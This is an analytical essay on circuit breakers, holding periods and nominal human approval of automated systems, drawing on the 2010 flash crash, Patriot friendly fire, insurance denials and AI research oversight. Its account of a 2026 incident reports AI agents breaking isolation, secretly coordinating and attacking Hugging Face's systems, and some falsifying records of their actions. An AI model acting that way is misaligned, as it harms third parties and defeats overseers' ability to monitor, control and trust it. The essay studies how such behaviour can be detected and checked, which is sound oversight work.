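The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows what an automatic stop can do. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling fast.

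At 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price had just dropped more than 1% in about half a second. Someone at the fund might have questioned the program in the previous 13 minutes, but nobody could have reacted to that last drop.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall. The safeguard worked without anyone understanding the crash. Regulators published their full findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of reports from the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

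This kind of safeguard, a rule that halts activity when a measurement passes a set limit, is called a circuit breaker. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply the missing offers. In its slides, the SEC (2010) also dates the rebound from the pause. The explanation is plausible, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Other buyers had to buy the rest, and some of them may have needed a few seconds to respond.

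But this was one event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. The low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. CME Group also has an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

The pause didn't protect other markets either. Many individual shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some trading firms' systems had shut themselves down, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real before resuming. Each shutdown may have been prudent for the firm, but it removed a possible buyer while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A market-wide pause avoids this because it stops buyers and sellers together.

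*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* calls for standard "deep breath mechanisms" across markets. Exchanges still use automatic pauses, and Interactive Brokers reports that several occurred in US share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after a tariff announcement. Their use is not evidence that they improve outcomes. When prices move because of real news, a pause may only delay the adjustment.

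A badly chosen limit can make a market fall worse. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It ended trading early on two of its first four trading days, and China then suspended it. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the breaker could halt trading.

A company could give its agents a similar breaker, such as one that pauses all 40 if they delete more than 100 files in a minute. The agents would not panic as investors might, but an agent that spread its deletions over an hour would stay under the limit.

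### Patriot crews in 2003

A crew cannot pause an incoming missile to gain time. Suppose a missile travels at a kilometre a second and a radar detects it 40 kilometres from its target, so it will land in 40 seconds. If the crew takes 20 seconds to identify it and 10 to decide, and the interceptor needs 15 to reach it, the response takes 45 seconds, which is five seconds too long.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. In another incident, an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

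The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. This would encourage automation bias even without time pressure. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not give the number of seconds the crews had.

The conditions also made false alarms likely. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

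The board recommended more operator oversight and control, but a crew with a veto still needs a way to tell an aircraft from a missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars. Better links would help a crew understand sooner what it is looking at. The board also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which let people make part of the decision before the flight, when they have time.

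### Twelve days in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The dates come from several accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and OpenAI published its own technical report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* adds the contacts between the two companies, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's account.

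| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents that should have been isolated start exchanging messages |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it was affected |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI links the two and begins containment |

Most of OpenAI's delay was in noticing the problem. It took eleven days from the first message to notice that something was wrong, and one more to connect it to the attack and begin containing it. If it had noticed within a day and responded at the same pace, it would have started containment on 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI may also have missed earlier warnings, because by its own account agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since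 May.

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did, but it still could not respond before the agents had gained extensive control. According to Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

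About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would need 73 eight-hour days to read them all. But that person would have needed to read only one message to learn that the agents were not isolated.

Random sampling might have found an agent using the message board, though probably not early enough. The test launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that eventually used the board were 4% of the total, and a reviewer who read 75 complete records chosen at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. But only about 50 agents had joined in the first few hours. If all 30,000 were already running by then, the reviewer would have needed to read about 1,800 records for the same chance, and each record was extremely long. An automatic alarm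 for any communication between isolated agents would have worked better here, provided someone read the alarm.

Understanding the incident afterwards was also slow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents. About 7% of the agents' records contained falsified actions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so they cannot explain why the incident took so long to notice.

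OpenAI took even longer to learn of access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found out in August, at least 32 days later, and detection was again the main source of delay.

### Staged release, holding periods and undo

Staged release means introducing a change to a small part of a system first. Suppose a company gives a new model to two of its 40 agents, and a fault takes four hours to detect. The new model will have taken 480 actions by then, compared with 9,600 if all 40 agents had switched. However, a trial can miss rare faults. By the rule of three, the fault rate could be as high as about 0.6% even after 480 actions without a fault.

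Knight installed its code in stages, but this did not help because the exchange programme it was written for did not start until 1 August. Staff had little chance to see the code handle real orders before then. The staging also contributed to the error, since a technician missed one server and nobody checked. Staging is useful only if each stage handles real work and someone compares the results before the next stage begins.

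A holding period delays an action's effect so that someone can cancel it. Its length should depend on how long faults take to notice. If a company compares its payments with its invoices every night, a one-hour hold on a payment made at 9 a.m. would end long before the comparison, while a hold until the next morning could catch a duplicate. The company can weigh the benefit against the cost:

hold if *p* × *s* × *E* > *D*

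Here *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *s* the share of wrong payments that someone would catch and cancel during the hold, *E* the loss from a wrong payment, and *D* the cost of the delay. For a €2,500 payment with a one in 1,000 chance of error and an 80% chance of catching it, the expected benefit of the hold is €2. That probably justifies holding a routine supplier's payment overnight, but not a traveller's payment for the last seat on a flight.

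Making actions reversible also gives people more time to act, until the saved copy expires or someone relies on the result. Other people's decisions can limit this, as they did after the 2010 crash. Exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level, but let many other trades at very low prices stand. Someone who sold a $100 share for $39 could get it back, while someone who sold for $41 generally could not. Cancelling a trade can also harm a buyer who has already sold the share on. Traders deciding whether to resume that afternoon had to consider that exchanges might cancel their trades, which may have kept some buyers away. CME Group asked for uniform cancellation rules, set in advance.

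### When delay costs more than it saves

Companies often use agents for their speed, and holding every action for an hour would remove that advantage. However, these safeguards need not slow every action. An enforced limit at Knight would not have delayed ordinary orders, and a circuit breaker causes little delay until it trips. If the company with 40 agents held only its 154 irreversible actions each day, more than 99% of its actions would go ahead at full speed, though work that depended on a held action would also have to wait.

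Delay can also be dangerous. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. If every crew had waited for certainty, some of those missiles might have got through. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design, but criticized it as poorly suited to the conditions of 2003. Commanders could decide in advance when a battery should fire automatically, such as during a mass attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, and require a crew's approval the rest of the time.

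Cyber defence raises the same problem. Hugging Face's attackers took about 17,600 actions in five days, and the company used an AI model to help end the attack. If software had to wait 15 minutes for approval before suspending each stolen account, an intruder could use every account in the meantime. If it suspended an account by mistake, an employee might lose 15 minutes of work. It therefore makes sense to let software suspend accounts and disconnect servers immediately and have a person review those decisions afterwards, but to require approval before it wipes a disk.

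This division depends on what happens while the protective measure is in force. Software can reconnect a hospital's server within seconds, but a patient whose records were unavailable during an emergency may already have been harmed. An attacker who learns what triggers the defences can also set them off to lock out legitimate users. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which servers software may disconnect by itself. For the others, it has to keep someone on call who can respond before an intruder does serious damage.

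## When human approval becomes nominal

A person may be on call, have enough time to respond, and still approve whatever the software proposes. Approval is nominal when a reviewer refuses bad actions at nearly the same rate as good ones. Such a reviewer is formally in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval, but that approval is almost no evidence that an action is safe.

### What an approval is worth

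Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed actions are bad, and a reviewer refuses a share *b* of the bad actions and a share *g* of the good ones. Among the actions that the reviewer approves,

share still bad = 0.01(1 − *b*) ÷ [0.01(1 − *b*) + 0.99(1 − *g*)]

Whenever *b* equals *g*, the result is 1%, the same as with no reviewer at all.

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Share of approved actions that are bad |
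|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude Code tester late in a session | 5% | 3% | 0.98% |
| Claude Code tester early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.86% |
| Fresh reviewer with a *d*′ of 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.19% |

The 5% and 17% come from the experiment in which testers met one planted dangerous command. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the table instead uses the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. On these figures, approval late in a session is almost entirely nominal. Each decision by a perfect reviewer would provide about 0.08 bits of information on whether an action is bad, while each decision by a tester late in a session provides about 0.00008 bits.

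But the two rates describe different people doing different work. If late testers refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, they would be ten times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, and a refusal would be a useful warning. Their approvals would still provide very little protection, lowering the share of bad actions only from 1% to 0.96%. The remedy would differ, however, because someone who recognises danger but seldom refuses may need rest or encouragement to refuse, while someone who cannot recognise it needs better information.

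Even a fully attentive reviewer gives only nominal approval if good and bad actions look the same. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) demonstrates this with automated approvers. In one of its test sets, each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. Approvers that read only the text blocked both versions. Approvers that predicted a command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocking, and only those that observed the effects reduced both. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two versions apart either.

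Approval can also be nominal for one kind of fault and useful for another. A reviewer who stops every deletion but never notices a leaked password can refuse a large share of bad actions overall while preventing no leaks.

### Insurance denials and military targets

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to find claims for tests or procedures that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials, often in batches. They denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023).

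At 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors' reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with 2,500 hours if they had spent 30 seconds on each. A person can read about five words of ordinary prose in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have consulted most patients' records. Their approval was almost certainly nominal for any error that only the record would reveal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. If the codes alone settled whether a claim was payable, a doctor might have had little to add. The denials would then be more defensible, but the doctor's signature would not have been a check on them. Nobody has published how often the doctors rejected correct and incorrect denials, which the definition requires.

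The second case is from the war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that they said marked people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its wide use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

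An officer who checks only a target's sex can catch only one kind of error. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants, including ten women. The officer removes the ten women and approves the other 990, of whom 90 are wrongly marked. The check has lowered the error rate from 10% to 9.1%.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions in international law and its own directives. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their account against the army's records. The accounts also cover partly different things, since the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Approval can still be nominal under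 a written duty to examine each target if nobody measures how officers carry it out.

### How review wears away

Review can become nominal without anyone deciding that it should, usually starting with a high volume of cases. Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025).

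In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe how generative AI has shifted work from the people who write documents to the people who check them. Writers used to do about 80% of the work on a report and reviewers 20%, and these shares have now reversed. This can happen even if each review takes no longer than before. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour. The reviewer now does 80% of the work on each report. The writer can also produce 16 reports a day instead of one, which together need 32 hours of review. Tate and Yang found that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they could not keep up.

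Nominal approval becomes easier to justify after months without a serious fault, because checking looks like wasted effort. But some faults may have gone unnoticed, and the earlier checks may have prevented others.

Managers then see review as the bottleneck. If writing takes eight hours and review takes two, even instant writing makes the whole process only five times as fast, and any further gain has to come from cutting review. One senior manager told Tate and Yang of a plan to shrink an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. A reviewer who rejects a lot of work makes such a target harder to meet.

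Skill declines too, as the studies of doctors and junior developers suggested. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and loses the ability to notice when someone has deliberately left out a clause. Tate and Yang add that overloaded experts may resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them are more willing to trust the AI and sign quickly.

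Finally, the reviewer may still be blamed for harm after losing the power to prevent it. Madeleine Clare Elish named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person, who had little control over the system, takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

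The idea only partly fits the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while its safety operator was watching a video on a phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Most of the legal blame fell on the operator, although Uber had contributed to the failure. But the operator did have some control, because she could have braked.

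Review weakens when reviewers are held responsible for mistakes but cannot slow the flow of work. They gain little by checking harder, because they will be blamed anyway. The company also has less reason to find out whether they properly reviewed the work, because it can point to their signatures.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could also reinforce the decline. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and the evidence for the other steps is also uneven. Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion and conversations inside organisations, and the World Economic Forum piece is an opinion essay. No study has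 followed the same reviewers through all the stages.

### Approval in the AI companies' own research

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

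Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can do all of this without understanding the work. The 26% therefore measures how much Claude does, not whether the final approval is careful or nominal. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also mentions the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI, so the percentage is uncertain.

Staff at the companies have described reading less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they had no idea what they had been doing.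 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

These remarks come from only a few people, and someone who no longer reads code may still examine experimental results closely. But the companies have published nothing that would show whether their approvals are nominal. Both report how often people intervene in agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues note that this rate does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code and objected to it from one who saw an error message and told the agent to try again.

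Anthropic's central monitoring does not fill this gap. Business Today reports that the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are one or two in every 1,000, so the about 50 cases that reach a person come from 50 to 100 million transcripts.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a bank refuses a loan. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

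The word "solely" would be easy to evade if any signature counted, so regulators have said that a token review is not enough. As the World Economic Forum essay explains, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber and found that in several cases its staff played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, although Uber had argued that they made those decisions.

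Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software scores how likely people are to repay. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Like a 97% approval rate, such a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that the lender's staff were accepting the scores by reflex. But the ruling means that a company cannot show that a decision isn't automated merely by placing a person between the score and the customer.

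Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. When software identifies someone at a distance by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

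Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also covers less than its reputation suggests. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its high-risk list does not include ordinary coding agents. Where Article 14 applies, it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and Bodkin and colleagues observe that it leaves the required degree of understanding vague. Neither provision sets a minimum share of bad decisions that a reviewer must catch, so an organisation could supply a stop button, training and a written procedure and still have reviewers who approve good and bad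 decisions alike.

### Whether oversight can be repaired

Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. As a result, he found, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with the faults. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the justification and evidence before an agency went ahead.

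This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since it chooses the system and can test its reviewers. The argument about legitimacy assumes that governments would use fewer bad algorithms if they could not promise human oversight, which is hard to check. They might use the same ones with no reviewer, and then even the few errors that a tired reviewer catches would be missed.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Green about how badly oversight works at present but think better design could improve it. Besides breaks and rotation, they propose that software should sometimes prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind an approval, offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, and present a finished unit of work for review as a whole. They also recommend that employers ensure the reviewer does not benefit from the output being approved, drop targets that reward volume,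 and have experts regularly do the underlying task without AI.

The paper argues against assuming that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts with the user's authorisation. It also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because people rarely study them closely and no interface can fix a badly organised job. Both arguments are reasonable, but this is a position paper, and nobody has tested the measures as a package. If questions appear at every approval, users could start clicking through them without thinking.

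Passi and Singh call a pause button, approval prompt or progress report "nominal" when it gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions needed for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. A case from their laboratory fieldwork shows why observation matters. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range.

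Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units when the light comes on. The average increase is 6, and so is the middle fly's increase. A reviewer who sees only the 6 can't tell the proper analysis from the shortcut, however expert they are. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines, which should rise and fall in opposite phase when a fly walks. A glance at this plot could reveal an earlier error in the analysis. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. A well-chosen cue therefore helps a reviewer catch some faults, but approval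 remains nominal for others. Passi and Singh studied one laboratory closely, so their cases are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it does.

Others hold that approving each action was never a good measure of control. The Decoder reports that Anthropic warns against making such approval compulsory. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Managers control organisations this way, without approving every letter their staff send.

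The comparison holds if the exceptions reach the manager and the manager handles them carefully. Both conditions can be measured, and the definition of nominal approval applies unchanged to the second. A supervisor who confirms 97% of alerts as harmless, whether or not they are, has no more control than someone clicking through prompts. Supervision by exception can still be better, since a supervisor with fewer and more serious cases is more likely to make a real decision about each one, but calling a system "supervision by exception" does not show that it is working.

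### Tests for nominal approval

Planted faults are the most direct test, because the tester knows which actions are bad. If a reviewer approves all 20 planted faults, their chance of catching that sort of fault is probably below about 15%. The definition also depends on how the reviewer treats harmless actions. A reviewer who refuses 16 of 20 faulty actions and 15 of 20 harmless ones is barely distinguishing between them. A company could test for this by giving human reviewers the safe twins in *Shall We Approve?*, provided that the prompt or the reviewer's tools contained enough information to tell the twins apart.

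Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted faults. They also warn that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to pass the tests instead of reviewing well. For example, a reviewer who knows that the planted faults are always deletions will watch for deletions.

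Time per decision is easier to collect, but it can show only that a review was too quick, not that it was careful. Spending 1.2 seconds on a claim is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but spending a minute doesn't prove that anyone did, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. It is more useful to check whether review time rises with the difficulty of the case. If a reviewer takes 40 seconds over a ten-line change and 45 over a thousand-line one, they are probably not reading the longer change. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar check of whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

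A company can also use its ordinary records to estimate how often a reviewer refuses actions that should be refused, and how often the reviewer refuses actions that should be approved. But a refused action never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. A second, more careful reviewer therefore has to judge a sample of both refused and approved actions without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer refused 300 of 10,000 actions and approved the other 9,700. The table shows two possible results if the second reviewer checks all 300 refusals and 1,000 randomly chosen approvals.

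| | Screening reviewer | Nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions among the 300 refused | 30 | 3 |
| Bad actions among the 1,000 approvals checked | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated bad actions among all 10,000 | 127 | 100 |
| Share of bad actions refused | 24% | 3% |
| Share of good actions refused | 2.7% | 3% |

Both reviewers have an approval rate of 97%, and only the second check distinguishes them. That check would take 1,300 careful reviews, or about 11 hours at 30 seconds each, and probably much longer if the first reviewer made mistakes because 30 seconds was too short. It would also miss any bad action that whoever does it fails to recognize. Because each sample contains so few bad actions, chance could change the estimates considerably, so a company would need to repeat the check.

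Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding rather than their decisions. Independent experts choose and study a piece of research at an AI company, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They then call in the researchers responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

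The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has made up the shortfall, and repeated failures lead to heavier consequences. Bodkin and colleagues would hold the team collectively responsible and forbid penalties for individuals, to avoid creating a moral crumple zone.

The number of audits needed follows the sampling formula from earlier. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Seventeen passes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 16%, so a small programme can detect a widespread loss of understanding but cannot rule out a more limited one.

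No company has tried these audits. The auditors might depend on the company for income or access. Teams might also cram for the meeting, although the short notice is meant to prevent this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting outside evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

Bodkin and colleagues also claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless, which goes too far. A manager who cannot read code but insists on a good independent test will refuse bad changes more often than good ones, so their approval is not nominal. Conversely, an engineer might explain a system perfectly in an audit and then approve the next 50 changes to it without looking. To find out whether its approvals mean anything, a company would have to plant faults in the changes as well as question the approvers.
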